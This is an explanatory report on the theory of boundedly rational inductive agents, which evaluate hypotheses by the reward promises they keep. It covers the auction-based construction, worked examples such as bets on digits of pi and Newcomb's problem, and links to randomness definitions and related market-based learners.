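*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers agents that must predict a world containing themselves. They predict with a weighted mixture of all universes that a certain kind of program can generate. For the mixture to include the agent's own world, some of those programs must be able to contain agents that use the same mixture. The programs therefore get access to an oracle that reports the mixture's predictions, which in turn depend on the oracle. The paper proves that a self-consistent oracle exists, including one for Solomonoff's prior, which favours simple programs. This approach resembles the reflective oracles of Leike and colleagues. It describes an ideal, because no program can compute predictions from Solomonoff's prior exactly.

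*Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses using logical inductors for agents that can read each other's source code. An agent may have to act before it can prove what an unfamiliar program will do. While it searches for a proof, it could use the market's price for "the opponent cooperates" as its degree of confidence. That price estimates what the opponent will do, but not how the opponent would respond if the agent acted differently, which is what the explorer in the Prisoner's Dilemma got wrong.

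## Trusting hypotheses that keep their promises

Caspar Oesterheld arrived at this theory by asking how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory. As he told Chi (2024), in *How to do conceptual research*, he started from logical induction, which handles limited computing power but doesn't work well for building such an agent. Economists who study prediction markets had met essentially the same problem, but one of their solutions relied on randomisation, which didn't suit his purpose. With Conitzer he found a mechanism in which advisers bid for the right to decide, and with Demski he developed it into a general criterion of rational choice.

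In an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, Oesterheld explained the idea with a chess example. A player who knows nothing about chess has ten advisers. For a regret minimiser, each adviser only names a move. In the new theory, each adviser also predicts how well the move will turn out, for instance that moving a knight to f3 gives a 60% chance of winning. Whenever the player follows an adviser's advice, he can compare the result with that adviser's prediction.

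### Why untaken options have no rewards

Oesterheld and colleagues define a reward only for the option the agent takes, which removes the contradiction in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent gets 1/2 when it takes the sure option and 0 when it takes the risky one. The expected-utility maximiser reached a contradiction because it had to value the option it was not going to take.

Theories that do need such values must also define them for acts the agent is certain not to take. The agent gives these acts probability 0, so its expected reward given any of them is undefined. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines the missing values with a "conditional completion". This method takes a sequence of models that give every act positive probability and approach the agent's actual beliefs, then uses the limit of their predictions.

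The result can depend on which sequence one picks. Suppose an agent and its twin play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and the agent is certain that both will cooperate. If the models give a shrinking probability to both players defecting, then in the limit the agent believes that if it defected, its twin would too, so cooperating is best. If they instead give that probability to the agent defecting alone, the agent is still certain that both will cooperate, but defecting looks better because it believes its twin would cooperate even if it defected.

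Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this choice, but their agent can learn about an option only by taking it. As Oesterheld explained on AXRP, one can check whether somebody's predictions come true without acting on them, but a person who ignores advice to exercise more will never learn whether it was good.

### The definitions

In each round the agent makes a choice $c_t$ and states an estimate $e_t$, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will receive. A hypothesis $h$ likewise recommends an option $c^h_t$ and promises a reward $e^h_t$ for taking it.

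The criterion is relative to a set of hypotheses, $\mathbb{H}$, which should contain every hypothesis the agent is willing to consider. This set could be all computable hypotheses, all three-layer neural networks or all 8-megabyte programs. It plays a similar role to the set of procedures in Exp4, or the set of possibilities to which a Bayesian gives some probability. Oesterheld and colleagues mostly use the hypotheses that a computer can run within a given time limit.

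An agent does not overestimate if its average error

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t-r_t)$$

is at most zero in the limit. More exactly, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there must be a round after which the average never exceeds $\varepsilon$. This condition is one-sided. The agent may underestimate its rewards for ever, and if it always estimates 0 it meets the condition whatever it does.

The other condition requires the agent to test a hypothesis to justify an estimate lower than the hypothesis's. A hypothesis $h$ outpromises the agent in round $t$ if $e^h_t>e_t$, and $B_h$ is the set of rounds in which this happens.

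A test set $M_h$ is a set of rounds in which the agent takes the option that $h$ recommends, so $c_t=c^h_t$ for every $t$ in $M_h$. It need not include every such round. But Oesterheld and colleagues have the agent list the tests as it makes its choices. If it could draw up the list afterwards, it could count only the rounds that went badly.

The record of $h$ after $T$ rounds is the sum, over its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised:

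$$l_T(h)=\sum_{t\in M_h,\;t\le T}\left(r_t-e^h_t\right).$$

Here is how a record develops over five rounds:

| Round | Agent's estimate | Promise of $h$ | Is it a test? | Reward | Record of $h$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | No | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.2 | −1.0 |

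The hypothesis outpromises the agent in every round except round 2. The agent's estimates exceed its rewards by 0.2 in total, or an average of 0.04 per round.

The agent covers $h$ if either $h$ outpromises it in only finitely many rounds, or the record $l_T(h)$ goes to minus infinity as $T$ runs through the rounds in $B_h$. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, is an agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in $\mathbb{H}$.

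Many hypotheses need no tests. Suppose the options are a sure reward of 1/3 and a sure reward of 2/3, and the agent estimates that it will get 2/3. A hypothesis that recommends the option worth 1/3 and accurately promises 1/3 never outpromises the agent, so the agent can ignore it. The agent only needs to keep testing hypotheses that outpromise it infinitely often.

These tests can become very rare. Suppose the agent usually takes an option with a reward of 0.6, and a bad hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 from an option that gives 0. If the agent tests the hypothesis in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs 20 tests in the first million rounds. By then the hypothesis's record has fallen to −20, and it will keep falling without limit. The agent has lost only 12 in reward by running the tests, or 0.000012 per round.

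Refusing to run tests doesn't help the agent, because an untested hypothesis has a record of zero. This is why a BRIA can't get stuck taking the \$5 in Garrabrant's five-or-ten problem. The hypothesis "take the \$10 and promise 1" has a record of zero whether or not the agent ever tests it, so the agent may estimate less than 1 in only finitely many rounds. Since it mustn't overestimate, it has to earn 1 per round on average, and only the \$10 pays that much.

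A hypothesis can also specialise by promising 0 in every round outside its field, which can't hurt its record because rewards are never negative. In AXRP, Oesterheld gives the example of a hypothesis that bids seriously only once in 10,000 rounds, on one special kind of decision. Suppose one hypothesis can earn 1 in even rounds, another can earn 1 in odd rounds, and each earns only 0.5 in the other rounds. Low regret against the better of the two guarantees an average of 0.75. If each hypothesis promises 1 in its own rounds and 0 elsewhere, a BRIA must earn an average of 1. A regret minimiser can match this only if somebody adds the combination of the two to its list of procedures.

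### The bet on π, one condition at a time

Oesterheld and colleagues turn the bet on a remote digit of π into a series of bets. In round $t$, one option pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π and the other pays a known amount $x_t$. Suppose $x_t$ alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. If the digits are as unpredictable to the agent as coin tosses, the agent should learn to choose $x_t$ when it is 0.6 and the digit when $x_t$ is 0.3.

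Suppose first that the agent only has to avoid overestimating. It could take the digit every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, because its estimates and rewards would both average 1/2. It could also take the sure amount every time and estimate whatever the sure amount was in the previous round. The errors would cancel, so their total would never exceed 1. The agent could even make the wrong choice in every round, as long as its estimates were low enough.

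Suppose the agent also covers the hypothesis "take the sure amount and promise exactly that amount". This hypothesis always keeps its promise, so its record is zero on any set of tests and can't go to minus infinity. It may therefore outpromise the agent only finitely often. From some round on, the agent estimates at least $x_t$, and because it doesn't overestimate, it must earn at least 0.45 on average. The agent may still take the sure amount every time.

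The last hypothesis to cover is "take the digit and promise $1/2-\varepsilon$", for a small $\varepsilon$ such as 0.01. Each test gives a reward of 1/2 on average, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test. After a million tests it should be about 10,000, and luck will typically shift it by only about 500. The record can't go to minus infinity, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49 in every round. If the agent covers such a hypothesis for arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$, its estimates must be at least 1/2 in the limit.

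The promise has to be slightly below 1/2. If a hypothesis promised exactly 1/2, its record would wander like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses and would eventually fall below any given level. The agent could wait for a record of −1 before rejecting the hypothesis once, then for −2 before rejecting it again, and so on, and so reject it infinitely often without breaking the rule.

Together, these conditions require the agent's estimates to be at least the larger of 1/2 and $x_t$ in the limit, so it must earn at least 0.55 on average. An agent that can't predict the digits can't earn more than that. Each wrong choice loses it 0.1 or 0.2, so the share of wrong choices must go to zero.

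| Conditions on the agent | Lowest average reward they allow | What the agent might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It does not overestimate | 0.40 | Take the digit when the sure amount is 0.6, and the sure amount when it is 0.3 |
| It also covers "take the sure amount" | 0.45 | Always take the sure amount |
| It also covers "take the digit", with promises just under 1/2 | 0.55 | Make the right choice in nearly every round |

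The argument depends on the agent's tests being independent of the digits. An agent that could foresee the digits could test "take the digit" only when the digit was 0, which would ruin the hypothesis's record. Oesterheld and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent lacks the computing power to predict the digits better than chance.

If some hypothesis in $\mathbb{H}$ could predict the digits, it could recommend the digit and promise 1 whenever the digit was 1, and otherwise recommend the sure amount and promise $x_t$. It would keep every promise, so the agent would have to match it. If half the digits were 1 for each value of $x_t$, matching it would raise the agent's average to 0.725. The agent only has to respond to the promises that hypotheses make and keep, so it never has to decide whether the digits are random.

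### The sure half and the single box

The same reasoning applies to the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The hypothesis that recommends the sure 1/2 and promises 1/2 always keeps its promise, so from some round on the agent must estimate its reward to be at least 1/2, and it must then earn at least 1/2 on average. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure 1/2 in nearly every round.

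A rival hypothesis might recommend the risky option and promise 1, on the grounds that the agent is about to take the sure 1/2. Because this promise exceeds the agent's own estimate of 1/2, the agent has to keep testing the hypothesis. The argument may sound convincing in every round, but its premise is false whenever the agent acts on it. Each time the agent tests the hypothesis by taking the risky option, it gets 0 and the rival's record falls by 1.

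In Newcomb's problem the agent learns to one-box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a version in which the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if the agent one-boxes and 0.25 if it two-boxes. One-boxing pays \$750,000 on average and two-boxing pays \$251,000. Dividing by the largest possible payment, \$1,001,000, gives rewards of about 0.749 and 0.251.

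A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and promises 0.74 will keep improving its record if the agent tests it. The agent's estimate must therefore reach 0.74, and the same is true of any promise below 0.749. Two-boxing pays far less, so the agent can earn this much only by one-boxing in nearly every round. A hypothesis based on the causal argument might recommend two-boxing and promise \$1,000 more than one-boxing pays, but each test would lower its record by about 0.5 on average.

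Oesterheld and colleagues observe that BRIAs generally make the choices that evidential decision theory recommends in problems of this kind. But a BRIA relies on its tests, whereas an evidential decision theorist would calculate the expected reward given each act. That calculation needs conditional probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues know of no formal account in the decision theory literature of how to assign them.

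Cooper and colleagues study a way for causal decision theory to recommend one-boxing as well. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. One-boxing causes the predictor to put \$1,000,000 in the box if the agent is the simulation, and costs \$1,000 if it is the real agent, so on average it is worth \$499,500 more than two-boxing. Unlike a BRIA, an agent that reasons this way needs a model of how the prediction is made and a rule for dividing belief between the real agent and its copies.

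The argument for one-boxing requires the predictor to be accurate even in the rounds in which a BRIA runs tests. If the predictor knows only the agent's habits, as in Garrabrant's version with the market, the opaque box will be full during a rare test of two-boxing, and the promise of an extra \$1,000 will come true. The argument then fails, because one-boxing no longer has a fixed average reward that a hypothesis could safely promise.

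### Why hypotheses have to promise anything

A simpler theory would have the agent follow whichever rules have brought it high rewards. Psychologists call this principle the law of effect. An animal tends to repeat responses that were followed by satisfaction and to drop those that were followed by discomfort. Situations rarely repeat exactly, so an agent would have to apply the law to general rules for choosing rather than to single acts. Many reinforcement learning algorithms implicitly do something similar.

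Oesterheld and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In each round the agent sees a menu of numbers between 0 and 1, picks one, and receives that number as its reward. It compares two rules. The good rule takes the highest number. The bad rule takes the lowest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the highest number. Suppose half the menus are poor, with the numbers 0.1 and 0.4, and half are rich, with 0.6 and 0.9. The agent happens to test the good rule on poor menus and the bad rule on rich ones:

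| Rule | Menus in its tests | Average reward in its tests | Average reward over all menus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good: take the highest number | 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Bad: take the lowest number above 1/2, if any | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

Judged by these tests, the bad rule looks better, although the good rule does at least as well on every menu.

Comparing rewards with promises corrects for differences between menus. The hypothesis "take the highest number and promise it" promises 0.4 on a poor menu and 0.9 on a rich one. It always earns exactly what it promises, so its record is zero whichever menus the agent tests it on, and the agent must eventually estimate and earn as much as it promises. The bad rule can also make promises that it keeps, of 0.4 and 0.6, but these never exceed the estimates of an agent that expects 0.9 from a rich menu.

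Testing the good rule in even rounds and the bad rule in odd ones won't give them similar menus if the rich menus come in odd rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that every deterministic schedule has this weakness, because some series of decisions will have rewards that are related to the schedule. The agent can't know in advance which features of a decision matter.

The other solution is to assign the tests at random, as in a medical trial. If the agent tosses a fair coin in each round to decide which rule to test, each rule is tested on about half of the rich menus, and the test averages approach 0.65 and 0.50. In the long run, this balances every feature of the decisions, including those nobody has thought of. But the coin must be independent of the decisions and their rewards.

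Each solution therefore has an extra requirement. Randomised tests work for rules that make no predictions, such as a chess adviser who only names moves, but they need independent randomisation. Promises work without randomisation, but a hypothesis must include a roughly accurate estimate of the reward its recommendation will bring. A hypothesis that only identifies the better of two options can't safely promise much, and the criterion doesn't require the agent to follow a hypothesis that promises little.

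### What testing costs

On the AXRP podcast, Oesterheld discussed the drawbacks of testing hypotheses. A BRIA must sometimes follow a hypothesis that has done terribly so far, because its poor record may be due to bad luck. If following it would be disastrous, the agent will occasionally cause that disaster. A logical inductor can test a new trader with less risk. It gives the trader a tiny amount of money, so the trader's bets hardly move the prices, and a good trader will still grow rich. An agent that has to choose between options can't limit the risk this way, because it must either follow a recommendation or not.

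A BRIA's choices therefore don't settle completely. Suppose that in each round it must name the most it would pay for a share that is worth \$1 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. The right answer is 50 cents, and in the long run the BRIA gives it in nearly every round. But it also gives every other answer infinitely often, including \$1, because some hypotheses keep recommending those answers with high promises. A logical inductor's price for such a share, in contrast, does approach 50 cents.

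How quickly the agent learns depends on how soon it tests a good hypothesis and how much time it spends on bad ones. An agent that tests every new hypothesis early will find the good one sooner, but will also act on bad advice more often afterwards. The criterion allows any balance between the two, provided that the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run and keeps testing every hypothesis that continues to outpromise it.

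## Building such an agent, and what is proved about it

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA exists for any list of hypotheses by constructing one. In each round, this agent holds an auction in which the hypotheses bid virtual money for the right to decide. On AXRP, Oesterheld explained the theory through this auction because he finds it slightly more intuitive than the criterion, although he considers the criterion more important.

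### The auction

Number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each one an account that starts at 0. A hypothesis's wealth is the money in its account. A round then has four steps:

1. Every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Its bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and states the winning bid as its own estimate. The round counts as a test of the winner.
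3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis, including the winner, receives an allowance.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money when its bid wins and soon can't afford a high bid, while one that keeps its promises gets back what it paid. No step requires randomness, because any fixed rule can break ties.

The allowance has to meet two conditions. Over all rounds, each hypothesis must receive an unlimited amount, since otherwise a good hypothesis could lose everything in an unlucky streak and never be able to bid seriously again. But the amount paid out per round, averaged over the rounds so far, must go to zero. Suppose a hypothesis keeps promising 0.9 from an option that pays 0.5 on average. It loses at most 0.4 per win on average, so with a steady allowance of 0.1 per round it could afford to win at least a quarter of all rounds for ever. Oesterheld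 and colleagues suggest paying hypothesis $i$ an allowance of

$$A(n,i)=\frac{1}{n\,i^2}$$

in round $n$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ grows without limit, so every hypothesis eventually receives as much as it needs. The total for a single round is at most $1.645/n$, even with infinitely many hypotheses.

### Seven rounds of betting on π

Suppose an agent faces the series of bets on remote digits of π, with a sure 0.6 as the alternative, and has only two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 recommends betting on the digit and promises a reward of 0.9, while hypothesis 2 recommends the sure amount and promises 0.6. Suppose also that hypothesis 1 wins the opening tie and that the first four digits are 0, 1, 0 and 0.

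| Round | Wealth of 1 | Wealth of 2 | Bid of 1 | Bid of 2 | Winner | Reward | Allowance for 1 | Allowance for 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.900 | 0.250 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1.600 | 0.375 | 0.900 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 1.033 | 0.458 | 0.900 | 0.458 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
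| 5 | 0.383 | 0.521 | 0.383 | 0.521 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| 7 | 0.750 | 0.692 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 1 | the next digit | 0.143 | 0.036 |

Wealth is what each hypothesis has at the start of the round. In round 3, for example, hypothesis 1 starts with 1.6, pays 0.9, gets nothing back because the digit is 0, and receives an allowance of 0.333, which leaves it with 1.033.

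Two zeros in a row use up most of hypothesis 1's money. Hypothesis 2 has accumulated its allowance and wins round 5 with a bid of 0.521. It gets back 0.6, a small profit, and from round 6 on it can always afford its full bid of 0.6. The agent's estimate therefore never falls below 0.6 again.

Hypothesis 1 saves its allowance until it can outbid 0.6, and wins again in round 7. If the digit is 0, it is left with 0.143. If the digit is 0 each time it wins, its next wins come in rounds 13 and 24, and the gaps between wins keep growing because the allowance shrinks.

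Hypothesis 2 makes a profit in round 5 only because it can't yet afford to bid what it promises. With enough competition, such profits disappear. On AXRP, Oesterheld gave the example of a choice between a sure 5 and a sure 10. A hypothesis that bids 9 for the right to take the 10 would make money, but another would bid 10, win every time and break even.

### Why the auction produces a BRIA

The first thing to prove is that the agent doesn't overestimate in the long run. No account can go below zero, because a bid never exceeds the bidder's wealth and rewards are never negative. Money enters the accounts as allowances and rewards, and leaves them as winning bids, which are the agent's estimates. After $T$ rounds, therefore,

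$$\text{total wealth}=\text{total allowance}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-e_t).$$

Since the left side can't be negative, the sum of $e_t-r_t$ is at most the total allowance. After six rounds of the example, the estimates add up to 3.821 and the rewards to 2.2, so the agent has overestimated by 1.621 in total. The allowances add up to 3.063, and the remaining 1.442 is in the two accounts. With the allowance $1/(n\,i^2)$ and infinitely many hypotheses, the total overestimation after a million rounds is at most about 24, or 0.000024 per round.

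The agent must also cover every hypothesis. Suppose hypothesis $i$ outpromises the agent infinitely often, and let its tests be the rounds it wins. If it won only finitely often, its wealth would eventually grow by the allowance alone and exceed 1. From then on it could always bid its full promise. The agent's estimate is the highest bid, so it would never again be lower than that promise, which contradicts the assumption. The hypothesis therefore wins, and is tested, infinitely often.

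Its record must also fall without limit. A hypothesis never pays more than it promised, so its wealth is at least its total allowance plus its record. (Oesterheld and colleagues write this as an equality, which holds only if the hypothesis can always afford its promise, but the proof needs only "at least".) When the hypothesis outpromises the agent in round $T$, its wealth is below its promise and so below 1. Before that round, therefore,

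$$\text{record of } h_i \;<\; 1-\sum_{n<T}A(n,i),$$

and the right side goes to minus infinity. Before round 7 of the example, hypothesis 1 has received 2.45 in allowance, so its record must be below −1.45. It is in fact −2.6.

### How much computing power it takes

The agent can handle infinitely many hypotheses with finitely many calculations per round by paying no allowance to hypothesis $i$ until after round $i$. A hypothesis without money can't affect the auction, so in each round the agent only needs to run the finitely many hypotheses that have started receiving an allowance. Each hypothesis's total allowance still grows without limit over time.

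Suppose every hypothesis runs in time $O(g(t))$, meaning at most a constant times $g(t)$ steps in round $t$, where $g$ grows at least as fast as $\log t$. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any list of such hypotheses that a computer can generate, a BRIA can run in time $O(g(t)\,q(t))$. The function $q$ can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, as long as it is easy enough to compute. For example, if the hypotheses take quadratic time, the agent can run in time $O(t^2\log\log t)$.

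This is very little overhead. The host of AXRP recalled that the logical induction algorithm takes something like $2^{2^x}$ steps. Oesterheld attributed the difference to logical induction having to search for prices at which all the traders' orders fit together, whereas the auction only has to find the highest bid. But the factor $q(t)$ has to cover the number of active hypotheses, and $\log\log t$ is still below 3 after a million rounds, so an agent with this little overhead is considering only a few hypotheses by then.

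The overhead can't disappear altogether. If the hypotheses include everything that a computer can run in time $O(g(t))$, then the agent itself can't run in time $O(g(t))$. Suppose it could. One of the hypotheses could then do the following:

- If there are at least two options and the agent's estimate is below 1, work out what the agent will choose, recommend a different option and promise 1.
- Otherwise, promise 0.

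Whenever the first case arises, this hypothesis outpromises the agent but recommends an option the agent doesn't choose, so the agent can never test it then. Tests in other rounds can't lower its record, because it promises 0 in those rounds. If the first case arises infinitely often, the agent fails to cover this hypothesis and isn't a BRIA. Therefore no computable agent can be a BRIA for all computable hypotheses, apart from exceptions such as an agent that always estimates 1 and earns it.

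The argument resembles the Simplified Adversarial Offer, but a hypothesis replaces the predictor. The auction avoids the problem because a hypothesis would have to run all the active hypotheses to predict the agent, and their number eventually exceeds any constant.

### Other learners that hold auctions

In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) trace learning by auction to the computer scientist John Holland, whose "bucket brigade" let simple rules bid for the right to post messages. Later versions include Baum's Hayek machine, in which programs bid at each step for the right to act and collect the reward. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's own version limits each bid to the bidder's wealth, as the BRIA auction does.

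These learners handle tasks with many steps, so the winner pays its bid to the previous winner. A program can then profit from a move that earns no reward but leaves the task in a state the next bidder will pay for. In the BRIA auction nobody receives the bid, because each round counts on its own. On AXRP, Oesterheld suggested an extension in which hypotheses promise the total of present and future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and the winner receives the money gradually as those rewards arrive. He hadn't analysed this in detail.

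Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help to build better real systems. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a related auction among language-model agents with different instructions. Each agent has a fixed bid, and the system deletes agents that run out of money. A new agent starts with a bid just above those of its competitors, which guarantees it at least one test.

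On a set of mathematics problems, a group of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent using the same model. The average over runs was 43.9%, below the single agent's score. Auctions of this kind can coordinate language models, but the guarantees for BRIAs don't carry over, because the bids are not promises about a particular decision and a deleted agent gets no allowance to try again with.

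### Options with a guaranteed payoff

The two conditions in the definition of a BRIA guarantee it certain rewards, whether or not it uses an auction. Suppose that in every round some option $a_t$ pays at least $L_t$ whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient hypothesis can identify the option and calculate $L_t$. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA covering all efficient hypotheses then earns at least the average of the $L_t$ in the long run:

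$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-L_t)\;\ge\;0 .$$

The proof is the same as for the sure 1/2 in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, this time using the hypothesis "take $a_t$ and promise $L_t$", whose record can never be negative.

This protects a BRIA from schemes to extract money. A buyer facing the Adversarial Offer can always walk away with a profit of 0. On a scale where losing \$1 counts as 0 and gaining \$2 counts as 1, walking away is worth 1/3 and buying a box is worth 1/4 on average. A BRIA that faces the offer repeatedly must average at least 1/3, so the share of rounds in which it buys a box must tend to zero. It also learns to refuse the seller's offer to call off the sale for 20 cents, if that offer is a separate round.

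A guaranteed reward helps the agent only if some efficient hypothesis can find the guarantee. For example, a mathematical fact may guarantee that an option gives a reward of 0.8, but a BRIA may ignore that option for ever if nobody can establish the fact in the time available.

### Lotteries

A similar result holds for options with random rewards. Suppose the reward for taking $a_t$ is an independent draw from a distribution with mean $\mu_t$, and an efficient hypothesis can identify the option and calculate the mean. Then, with probability 1, a BRIA earns at least the average of the $\mu_t$ in the long run.

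The proof follows the argument for bets on the digits of π, using a hypothesis that recommends $a_t$ and promises $\mu_t-\varepsilon$, or 0 if that is negative. By the law of large numbers, the rewards exceed the promises by $\varepsilon$ on average in the tests where the hypothesis promises more than 0. The other tests can't lower its record.

The agent may use everything it has seen to decide when to run a test. This can't bias the result because the agent decides before the draw, just as a gambler can't change the long-run average of a fair coin by choosing which tosses to bet on.

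If several lotteries are available, $a_t$ can be whichever has the highest mean. The two bets from the start of this report each either lose €10 or win €20. The first has a one-in-two chance of losing, and the second has a two-in-three chance. If a loss counts as 0 and a win as 1, their means are 1/2 and 1/3. A BRIA that must choose between these bets in every round must average at least 1/2, so it takes the first in nearly every round.

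### Payoffs that only look random

The digits of π are fixed rather than drawn independently at random, so the law of large numbers doesn't apply to them. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore need a definition of "random" that a fixed sequence can meet.

The definition goes back to Richard von Mises, who wanted to base probability on long-run frequencies. He considered a sequence of zeros and ones random if it has a limiting frequency that stays the same in any subsequence selected by a rule that uses only earlier terms. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has a limiting frequency but is not random, because the rule "take every second term" selects only ones. If every conceivable selection counted as a rule, no sequence would be random. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Abraham Wald showed that random sequences exist for a suitably restricted set of rules, and Alonzo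 Church proposed in 1940 to allow exactly the rules that a computer can carry out.

By Church's definition the digits of π are not random, since a program can compute them and pick out the ones. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also limit the time a rule may take. A sequence of payoffs $y_t$ is random with means $\mu_t$, for rules with time limit $O(h(t))$, if every infinite set $S$ of rounds that such a rule can pick out in advance satisfies

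$$\frac{1}{|S_{\le T}|}\sum_{t\in S,\;t\le T}(y_t-\mu_t)\;\longrightarrow\;0,$$

where $|S_{\le T}|$ is the number of rounds in $S$ up to $T$. (Their printed formula leaves out the division, but their proof uses the average. Without the division, even fair coin tosses would fail, because their running total keeps wandering.)

The bets on π use the digit at position $2^t$ because of the time limit. In round 100 that position is about $10^{30}$, and a rule with quadratic running time has only some multiple of 10,000 steps. Nobody knows how to guess the $n$-th digit better than chance in far fewer than $n$ steps.

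Von Mises remarked that the fifth digits in a table of logarithms for the numbers up to 10,000 look roughly like a random sequence, although a program can compute logarithms too. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* speculates that he may have been thinking of something similar, sequences that only have to withstand simple rules.

With this definition, the guarantee for lotteries extends to payoffs that are merely unpredictable. If the payoffs of $a_t$, in the rounds when a BRIA takes it, are random for rules with the same time limit as the agent, then the agent earns at least the average of the means $\mu_t$ in the long run. The proof uses the same hypothesis as before. The agent's procedure for deciding when to test this hypothesis is a rule within the time limit, so the average reward in the tests must match the average of the means. The hypothesis therefore beats its promises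 by $\varepsilon$ on average.

The payoffs must be unpredictable to the agent and not just to its hypotheses, which is a stronger requirement because a BRIA needs more computing power than the hypotheses it covers. They must also be unpredictable given everything the agent has seen, including hints in the list of options, such as a remark that the trillionth digit of π is 2. *On Resource-bounded versions of the van Lambalgen theorem* (2017) shows that this kind of dependence can be asymmetric when computing time is limited, so that one sequence is unpredictable to someone who knows a second, while the second is predictable to someone who knows the first.

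Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet the definition. Razeto and Rossi counted seven-digit numbers in 628 stretches of the known decimal digits and found no bias. But the known digits correspond to about $2^{50}$ binary digits, which cover only the first 49 bets in the series, and the theorem requires every rule within the time limit to fail in the long run.

### A stricter kind of randomness

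Von Mises's kind of randomness is fairly weak. *Randomness* notes that some sequences pass all of Church's rules but violate the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how widely the running totals of fair coin tosses swing. Jean Ville had already found that, for any countable set of selection rules, some sequence passes them all with a limiting frequency of 1/2 even though the ones never outnumber the zeros at any point.

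A gambler who knew this could get rich without risking debt. If the lead of the zeros grows without limit, betting a fixed sum on 0 every time is enough. If the lead instead keeps returning to some lowest level, the digit after each return must be 0, so the gambler can safely bet on it.

For a BRIA this weakness is an advantage, because the guarantee then covers more sequences. In Ville's sequence the share of zeros still tends to 1/2, even in the subsequences the rules select, so the hypothesis "take the digit and promise 0.49" earns more than it promises.

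Ville proposed a stricter test based on betting. A martingale is a betting strategy at fair odds for a gambler who can't go into debt. If $d(w)$ is the gambler's money after the digits $w$, then

$$d(w)=\tfrac12\,d(w0)+\tfrac12\,d(w1),$$

where $w0$ and $w1$ are $w$ followed by a 0 or a 1. The strategy succeeds on a sequence if the gambler's money exceeds every limit at some point. Oesterheld and colleagues call a sequence "Schnorr random", after the mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr, if no martingale that a computer can calculate within the time limit succeeds on it. Schnorr's own definition is less demanding, since it rules out only strategies whose gains repeatedly exceed some computable bound that grows without limit.

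If the payoffs of $a_t$ are zeros and ones that are random in this sense, a BRIA earns at least 1/2 on average. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent's average reward keeps falling below 1/2 by some fixed amount, then for some $\varepsilon$ the agent must keep rejecting the hypothesis "take $a_t$ and promise $1/2-\varepsilon$". The hypothesis's record must then go to minus infinity, so at infinitely many points the share of zeros in its tests exceeds the share of ones by a fixed margin. A gambler who bets a small enough fraction of their money on 0 in each test, and nothing in other rounds, would eventually have more than any given amount, which contradicts the assumption that the payoffs are random.

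For example, suppose 55% of the tests give 0, and the gambler starts with \$1 and always bets a tenth of what they have. They have about \$150 after 1,000 tests and about \$22,000 after 2,000. The agent decides when to run the tests, so following this strategy takes hardly more computing time than running the agent.

Apart from small differences in running time, every sequence that no such gambler can beat also passes the selection rules. The betting version therefore covers fewer sequences than the earlier guarantee, and only those with mean 1/2, but its proof confirms that the result doesn't depend on von Mises's particular idea of randomness.

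### How much of expected utility comes back

When a BRIA chooses between lotteries whose means are easy to calculate, it ends up behaving almost like an expected-utility maximiser. The same holds for bets on remote digits of π, if the digits are as unpredictable as they seem. The agent only has to give a fair trial to hypotheses that calculate expected utilities, rather than calculate them itself. Such a hypothesis only has to give the correct mean reward for the option it recommends.

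The resemblance is limited to average behaviour over many rounds, and depends on having means that an efficient hypothesis can work out.

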